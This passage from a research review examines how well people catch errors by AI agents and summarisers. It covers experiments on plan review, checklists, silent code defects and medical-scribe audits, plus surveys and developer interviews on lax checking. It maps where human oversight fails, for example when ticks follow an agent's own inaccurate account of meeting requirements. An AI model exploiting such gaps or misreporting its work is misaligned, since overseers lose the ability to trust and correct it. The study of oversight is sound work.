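Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. Some could supervise the execution by approving each action the agent proposed, commenting on it or specifying a different one. Others could do both, and the rest could do neither.

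The agent's original plan was flawed in three of the six tasks. One kind of flaw is easy to overlook. The agent turned each main step of the plan into a single action, so it might carry out only one of two actions listed in the same step. In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. A reader who saw both transactions in one main step could reasonably think the plan was complete. The tutorial explained the one-action rule, but users of real agents may not know how the software interprets a plan.

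Participants' involvement helped to repair flawed plans and mistakes in execution, which improved the results, but it did not bring people's trust closer in line with the quality of the agent's work. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. The right answer was yes if an expert grader had given the plan full marks, and no otherwise. Half of the six unedited plans had full marks, so a person who trusted them all would have been right half the time. He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans misled people. It may also be that people who had edited a plan were partly judging their own work, and an error they had missed while editing would be just as easy to miss when they were asked about trust.

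Editing could also make a plan worse. Three of the original plans were already correct, so participants could not improve them. Involvement in planning also increased mental effort and reduced people's confidence in their decisions. It is therefore most worthwhile when the plan is likely to be flawed, but users often can't tell in advance whether it is.

### Questions that make people examine a plan

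A cognitive forcing function is a step in a procedure that makes people stop and think before they can continue. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first one. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions for AI plans in an experiment with 214 people.

Participants reviewed a plan and a finished draft for each of five writing tasks, both written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Ghosh and colleagues planted errors in three of the plans. A plan for analysing app reviews contained a wrong step, a plan for tidying up the minutes of a council meeting lacked a necessary step, and a plan for summarising a news article included unnecessary steps. They also define misordered steps as a type of error, but none of the five plans had any. Each draft followed its plan, so any error in the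 plan carried over. Participants could therefore see what a plan had produced while reviewing it, which differs somewhat from approving a plan before it is executed.

Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were. They then completed the forcing function for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. Accepting work with a planted error counted as over-relying on the AI. The table shows how the groups ranked.

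| Group | People | What they did before the final rating | Over-reliance | Accuracy of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | Chose a step and identified what the AI had taken for granted | Lowest | Highest |
| Both exercises | 59 | Assumptions, then what-if | In between | Second |
| Control | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" | In between | Third |
| What-if | 50 | Chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed | Highest | Lowest |

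The assumptions group over-relied less than the what-if group, and the test results imply a gap of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points. This was the only statistically reliable difference in over-reliance. It gives some reason to ask about assumptions rather than hypothetical failures. The experiment doesn't establish that either question works better than a button marked "Proceed", because neither group differed reliably from the control group.

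A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found the lowest accuracy in the assumptions group and the highest in the what-if group, the reverse of the order in the table. It also found that people did better on the tasks with errors, although they did worse in the raw results. The statistical model may have predicted wrong answers, rather than right ones as the paper says. If so, the second analysis supports the first, and also suggests that the assumptions question led to higher accuracy than the control. Until someone clears this up, the benefit of the question remains uncertain.

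Asking about assumptions might help because it makes people look at steps they might otherwise skip. In separate interviews with 12 people, five went to the draft first and three used the plan only for reference. When asked about assumptions, one interviewee reread a step and realised that the AI had assumed it had information that was not in the source material. The question might also help because readers can check an assumption against the source. The what-if question required people to imagine a different plan and work out its consequences, which several of them found tiring.

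Participants rated the combined exercise as more helpful than either question alone, but there was no reliable evidence that it reduced over-reliance. A company that chose a design by user ratings would probably have picked the wrong one.

Some flaws in plans are much easier to notice than these. In Shi and colleagues' study, for example, unaided groups usually recognised unsafe robot plans. A dangerous step may be more noticeable than a missing step in a plan for editing meeting minutes.

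### Reasonable steps and wrong answers

The pizza order was one of three tasks in the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' three experiments, each of which had 12 participants from a large technology company. Participants could intervene as the agent worked, but one of nine completed pizza orders was still wrong, as were five of ten lists of tuna appetisers from a recipe site. The hardest task was working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve answers were wrong.

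In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and used an estimate. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Both were small steps in a long record, and checking only the arithmetic would not have revealed a problem with either.

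Participants accepted some wrong results even though they had noticed the problem. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that good enough. Better displays would not have changed these decisions, since both people already knew about the problem.

In the second experiment, participants judged answers that the agent had already produced. Eight of the 12 had taken part in the first. The researchers summarised the action record in three ways: as a flowchart of the main steps, as a short text linked to screenshots, and as a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. The full record was always available.

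Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each figure comes from only 23 judgements, and each design was tested on different tasks, so the flowchart may have had the hardest tasks. On some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct response.

People's reasons for accepting wrong answers are more informative than the ranking. They often said that the agent's process made sense. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". In one task, the agent had to find the worst-rated series with more than one season that starred Ted Danson and was available on Amazon Prime Video. It answered *Mr. Mayor*, but the correct answer was *CSI: Cyber*. Listing Danson's series, comparing their ratings and checking which ones Amazon offers would be a sensible method even if the final answer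 were wrong. Readers can approve of that method without checking whether the agent read the ratings correctly.

This is a particular risk for someone who approved the plan. The record tends to show the steps they agreed to, so it looks familiar and correct even if the agent carried out one of them badly.

### An interface that saved time

For the third experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the checklist. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Readers could click a requirement or an assumption to see the relevant part of the record and a highlighted screenshot.

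Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The counts in the first two rows of the table were calculated from the published averages. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
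| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

These effects are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. When people caught an error, they caught it faster with the new interface (g = −0.65), although the margin of error includes no difference. Across all answers, the reduction in time was smaller (g = −0.29). Accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18), and the table shows that the slight gain came from fewer false alarms, since the detection rate was 54% in both conditions.

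When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface than with the ordinary record (g = 0.85). With the ordinary record, they were much less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one, so a manager could, for example, have sent doubtful approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases, so low confidence no longer helped identify wrong approvals.

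The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account, so the interface showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement. The missing item in the pizza order would have received a tick too. A linked screenshot of the cart could still have exposed the error, but the tick gave people a reason not to open it.

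Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that many participants redid the task on the web, which may have narrowed the differences in results. People would seldom do this in ordinary use, as several participants said, and redoing the whole task removes most of the benefit of delegating it.

Listing assumptions did not raise the detection rate in this experiment, while Ghosh and colleagues' assumptions group had the lowest over-reliance. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one difference that could matter for design is that Ghosh and colleagues' participants had to work out an assumption and answer a question about it before they could continue. In the new interface, people could simply read the listed assumptions and move on.

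### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can run an agent's work as well as read about it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, so it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the tests did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

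One task was to add up what members of a club owed. The code had to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the silent defect made it ignore refunds as well. Suppose that somebody tries it with a few amounts in dollars:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of 40 | 40 | 40 |
| An approved charge of 40 and a cancelled charge of 25 | 40 | 40 |
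| An approved charge of 40 and a refund of 40 | 0 | 40 |

Only the last test exposes the defect. The second looks just as careful but can't reveal anything about refunds. Someone who runs only the first two has checked the code twice and, as far as they know, has good reason to feel reassured.

Nine of 12 people fixed this defect, which made it the easiest of the six. The hardest, which only one of 12 fixed, was in code that merged overlapping classes in a timetable. The code also merged classes that followed one another without overlapping. To find the defect, people had to test two classes where the second began exactly when the first ended.

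Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high for code that was still defective as for code they had repaired.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required tests. But in 23 cases they made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of these and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. When people ran the right test, they usually understood the result. The main difficulty was knowing what to test, much as a reader looking for omissions has to know what a summary should contain.

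Programming experience helped, with beginners fixing 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Spending more time may also have helped, since people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But part of that difference is the time it takes to repair code, so it doesn't show that people would have found the defects they missed if they had spent five more minutes.

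After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before but targeted them better. Some of the gain may have come from practice or suspicion of the experiment rather than the feedback; one participant concluded that there "might be a trap". Outside experiments, people who approve an agent's work often never learn which errors they let through.

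A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because the second figure comes from six people. The pattern does fit the low-prevalence effect found in visual search.

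### A diagram of the completed task

Wu and colleagues tested their software that turns an agent's completed steps into a diagram. Each box is an operation, and the lines show where its data came from and where it went. The reader can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, or run that step again.

Twenty regular users of AI agents watched recordings of an agent and judged whether it had completed each task successfully. They had the prompt, a progress checklist and the results in every session, and in half of the sessions they also had the diagram. The table shows how many people recognised that something had gone wrong.

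| What went wrong | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a job application as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt sent two groups of news articles to the wrong destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
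| All four tasks | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The most striking case is the missing list of books, which four of six people (67%) noticed without the diagram and all five (100%) noticed with it. These groups are small, so the overall result is stronger evidence that the diagram helped.

In that task, the agent was supposed to save all the books to one sheet, fiction to a second and non-fiction to a third. The prompt did not mention the third sheet, so the agent never made it. A reader who compared the agent's work only with the prompt would have found no fault. But participants also knew what the task was for, and the omission was visible in the diagram because similar branches led to the first and second sheets. One participant remarked, "There should be a third branch."

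The diagram helped much less with the fictional place. The agent had checked each applicant's location as it should, so the process had the right structure, and only the content of one step was wrong. To notice the error, the reader had to look at the application and know that the place did not exist.

This may explain why a diagram did well here while a flowchart did worst in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second experiment. The flowchart also showed the agent's steps, but many of the tasks in that experiment depended on whether the agent had read a web page correctly. A picture of the steps can expose one that is missing or leads to the wrong place, but when the agent takes the right steps and misreads a page, the picture makes it look competent.

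The diagram was most useful when people compared it with something else. The two people who looked only at the diagram both judged the task wrongly. People who had the diagram and compared information across sources, such as the prompt and the results, were right in 11 of 13 sessions. Without the diagram, people who made such comparisons were right in six of ten sessions, and only one of the ten people who just looked over the results was right. People chose how to check, so the more careful participants may account for part of this pattern.

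Every recording in Wu and colleagues' experiment contained an error, so they could not measure false alarms. The diagram may therefore have made participants more suspicious in general, as well as better at recognising errors. The experiment would need to include some successful tasks to separate the two effects. Participants with the diagram did remember more of the agent's steps and answer more questions about the process correctly, which suggests they understood it better.

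### Small samples and tasks that people understood

Most of these studies were small. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third experiment, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about 35% to 72%, even if all the judgements were independent. The new interface could therefore have considerably improved or worsened detection without the experiment showing it. The two larger studies, by He and colleagues and by Ghosh and colleagues, used models that are now outdated, and newer agents may make fewer mistakes or less obvious ones.

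Errors were also common. Half of the answers in the third experiment were wrong, and three of the five plans in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment had a planted error. If the low-prevalence effect applies to reviewing agents, detection rates will be lower when an agent is nearly always right. But no participant stood to lose real money or had to live with a faulty program, and people might check more carefully if they did.

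Participants could understand the tasks in full. Nearly everybody knows what a correct pizza order looks like. The plans in Ghosh and colleagues' main tasks had six steps, and each programming task involved a single function with written requirements. By contrast, a plan to reorganise a company's database might have hundreds of steps, some of which the person approving it could not explain. People would probably do worse at reviewing work beyond their expertise, since beginners fixed far fewer silent defects than advanced programmers did, even in short programs.

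Participants missed many errors even though they could read the plan itself, the action record, the code or the results, rather than only a summary. None of the five studies tested people who had to approve a plan after reading only a short summary of it.

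## Observations and surveys of everyday use

Studies of everyday use can't give a detection rate, because nobody has a list of the errors, as researchers do when they plant them. The evidence comes from users' comments, audits, browsing records and people's accounts of their own habits. Some of it shows how often people look at the source at all, whereas in most experiments the researchers decide whether participants see it.

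### Errors that users report

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians tested a tool for summarising patients' notes before their hospital system introduced it. They rated 208 summaries and commented on 147 of them. They knew they were testing the tool, and the hospital encouraged them to comment, so they may have read more critically than in ordinary work.

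The comments mentioned missing information 46 times, confusing information 20 times, and fabricated or otherwise wrong information five times. One physician noted that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although it was in one of the summarised notes. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits, mainly that the tool could handle only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Newer models can handle far more, so this limit should cause fewer omissions.

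The physician's own comment contradicts the paper's main text about the error in the summary of a patient's heart valve condition. In the main text, the cardiology note had "moderate" and the summary had "severe", but in the comment these are reversed. If the comment is right, the summary made a serious condition look milder than it was.

The researchers suggest that omissions may be a bigger threat than fabrications. The comments alone can't establish this, because they include only the errors that the physicians noticed, and the physicians may have noticed a larger share of the omissions than of the fabrications.

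The ten physicians' comments don't establish how much more common omissions were than wrong statements, because the physicians may have noticed omissions more often. Suppose they reported everything they noticed. If they noticed half of the omissions and a tenth of the wrong statements, the summaries contained about 92 omissions and 50 wrong statements. If they noticed both kinds equally often, omissions were about nine times as common. Williams and colleagues checked GPT-4's emergency summaries against the notes and found fabrications almost as often as omissions, which gives some reason to suspect that the ten physicians overlooked wrong statements. But that study's set-up inflated the fabrication rate, and the chart tool's length limit probably caused extra omissions.

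People also don't report everything they notice. Physicians rated some summaries positively but criticised them in the comments, so a hospital that collected only ratings would have missed those problems. Reports may fall because the tool has improved, or because users have stopped reading closely after finding it usually right.

### Errors in unsigned notes

An audit can count errors that users miss. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (August 2026) counted errors in notes by three commercial AI scribes, which draft medical notes from consultations. They ran 142 consultations through the scribes and got 565 notes. Most of the consultations were existing British and American ones, including 57 in which actors played the patients, and the team wrote the other 40.

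An AI model searched the notes and proposed 13,678 errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then checked each of these against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. They upheld 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the upheld errors and agreed with 32 of 33.

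Some of the errors could have harmed a real patient. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. One note gave half the paracetamol dose the doctor had specified. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.

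Fox and colleagues counted the errors before any clinician had reviewed the notes. The 31.3% therefore describes drafts, and a doctor reviewing them might correct some of the errors. The number of errors left after review matters for regulation as well as for patients. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises consultations for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and that classification relies on the review.

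If doctors missed two thirds of the flawed notes, as physicians did with flawed replies in the laboratory, about one signed note in five would contain an error. Doctors might do better with notes because they remember the consultation, or worse at the end of a busy clinic, since a full check can take longer than writing the note. Fox and colleagues say the obvious next step is to study what reviewers catch in these notes.

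The starting figure of 31.3% is also uncertain. The share of sampled notes found to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the AI reviewers were. The two clinicians also saw 13 possible errors that the models had rejected and judged all 13 to be genuine, which suggests that 31.3% is too low. But the scribes had no patient records to draw on, and excluding the errors that a record might have prevented (invented names, sexes and dates) lowers the figure to 24.8%.

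Fox and colleagues also cite a pilot in which physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported omissions in 18%. The audit found omissions in 15.4% of notes, but that figure depends on how strict its AI reviewers were. They rejected about 94% of the possible omissions from the targeted search, so a more lenient audit would have found omissions in many more notes. The similar rates therefore don't show that the physicians noticed nearly all the omissions.

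### How often readers open the source

Google puts an AI-written summary with links to its sources above the results of many searches. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports that 60% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they ever read such summaries.

Few people open the sources that a summary links to. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to share them, covering 68,879 searches in March 2025. When a summary appeared, people clicked a link in it on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

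The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers could match clicks only to the first three sources a summary cited. The gap between 8% and 15% may also have causes other than the summaries. Google showed summaries for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two, so people were often looking for different things when a summary appeared than when one didn't.

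Readers who never open the source can't catch errors that only the source would reveal, though someone who doesn't click may have missed nothing, since the summary may be right or the question trivial. Assume that everyone who clicked a link compared the page with the summary and caught errors at the same 74% rate as Irons and colleagues' participants, who had opened the full article. If people also clicked links as often in wrong summaries as in right ones, these checks would expose about 7% of the errors. The true figure could be higher if doubts about a summary prompt people to click, or lower because many people click for reasons other than checking the summary.

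In surveys, people describe themselves as more diligent. Press Gazette reports that 42% of people who use AI chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) gives a figure of about 4%, but as a share of all respondents in 27 countries and territories, most of whom don't use chatbots for news.

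The 42% and Pew's 1% don't directly conflict, because the first is a share of people and the second a share of visits, and people who get news from chatbots tend to be unusually interested in news. Still, Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the institute's annual news survey, warns in the podcast that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds better. Browsing records avoid both problems, although they can't show what a reader was thinking.

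### Trust in AI summaries

Complete trust doesn't seem to be the main reason people leave the sources unopened. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports an August 2025 survey of 5,153 US adults. Among those who had seen AI search summaries, only 6% said they trusted them a lot, while 46% said they had little or no trust in them. The survey and the browsing records cover different people and months, but together they suggest that many readers doubt the summaries and still don't check them.

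BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025) found a similar gap in a survey of 2,000 people in the UK. The survey timed answers to identify instinctive ones. While 64% instinctively agreed it is important to watch for errors in AI content, only 38% instinctively said they would question an AI-written summary. Just over a third of respondents trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and among those under 35, half did.

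Their caution would often have been justified, since the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had found at least one significant error in 45% of leading AI assistants' answers about the news. The BBC has a stake in this result because assistants summarise its journalism. Newer assistants may make fewer errors.

In the BBC and Ipsos survey, 84% said that a factual error would have a major impact on their trust in a summary, but this can only apply to errors they know about. In workshops, the researchers also showed 36 people real AI summaries containing errors. Many reacted with disbelief when told about an error, but some went back to skimming when a later summary looked tidy and cited familiar organisations. One participant said that "most of us skim and don't notice small errors". The researchers recorded how people reacted to known errors, but did not measure how many they would have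 found by themselves.

### Checking finished work

People may also question AI less when its output looks finished. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, used AI to classify users' behaviour in 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January. About 12% of these produced a document, a piece of code or a similar product. In those conversations, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to explain their goal at the outset, but less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or ask about Claude's reasoning (3.1).

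This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it may seem, because people who run the code or show the document to a colleague leave no trace of that check in the conversation. Factual accuracy may also matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page.

Interviews can uncover checks that happen outside the chat. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers who regularly used AI agents at work. The developers did much of their supervision before an agent started. They listed things it must not delete, wrote plans with it, and split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately.

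The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied rarely watched the agent work, and most never chose to read its reasoning. The researchers think this was partly because the small tasks finished quickly. The developers did most of their checking afterwards, and they checked more thoroughly when more was at stake. One said of serious software within a larger system, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration.

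Developers relied on four rules of thumb to save time. The last column of the table gives an example of an error that each rule could let through.

| Rule of thumb | What it saves | An error it could let through |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did what its plan described | Reading the code or the action record | The agent carries out an approved step badly |
| Code that passes its tests is correct | Reading the code | A requirement that no test covers |
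| A quick look will reveal problems | Reading outputs and change summaries closely | A small change that the summary leaves out |
| The agent can be trusted on unfamiliar subjects | Learning the subject | A mistake that only a specialist would recognise |

Laboratory results give reason to worry about these habits. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, for example, programmers fixed only 39% of the defects that passed the tests. Some of the developers knew that tests have limits and said that people must review the tests themselves.

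The third habit comes closest to approving work from a summary. One developer described reading the agent's closing summary of its changes and seeing that "it did the right thing based on what it said". This check can reveal contradictions in what the agent says, but not errors in a consistent account.

Reading all of a model's output does not guarantee that a reader will catch its errors. A developer who had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but admitted to not being a good judge of Go.

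These are people's own accounts, and nobody checked how many errors they missed. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in mid-2025 and mostly concerned small tasks, so they provide little evidence about how people supervise an agent that works for many hours.

### Whether oversight makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that supervising AI agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. Supervisors need to pay attention, know the subject and think critically, and they maintain these abilities largely by doing the work themselves, which they do less once an agent takes over. If the agent also asks for approval constantly, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The better the agent becomes, the less often people need to step in,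 and the less prepared they are when a serious error occurs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use people's responses to train later models, so careless approvals could reinforce bad behaviour.

The paper presents no new data. It relies on earlier research into automation, studies of how AI use affects people's thinking, and users' own reports, including the interviews with developers. Passi co-wrote both this paper and the interview study, so the two are not independent. The interviews took place at a single point in time, so they can show that developers take shortcuts but not that their ability to find errors has declined.

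That difference affects what would help. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more output than anyone can read. If that is the whole explanation, developers could still find the errors given enough time and a reason to look. But if they have lost the skill, extra time would help little, and they would need regular practice working without an agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend measures for both problems, such as building deliberate pauses into the software, rotating supervisors to protect their attention, and adopting procedures that preserve skills.

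Researchers could test whether skills decline by having developers look for planted errors in code, then repeating the test with similar code after the developers had worked with agents for a year. A comparison group would spend the year writing code by hand. If the first group's detection rate fell more than the comparison group's, even when everyone had ample time, that would be good evidence that supervising agents had weakened their ability to find errors.
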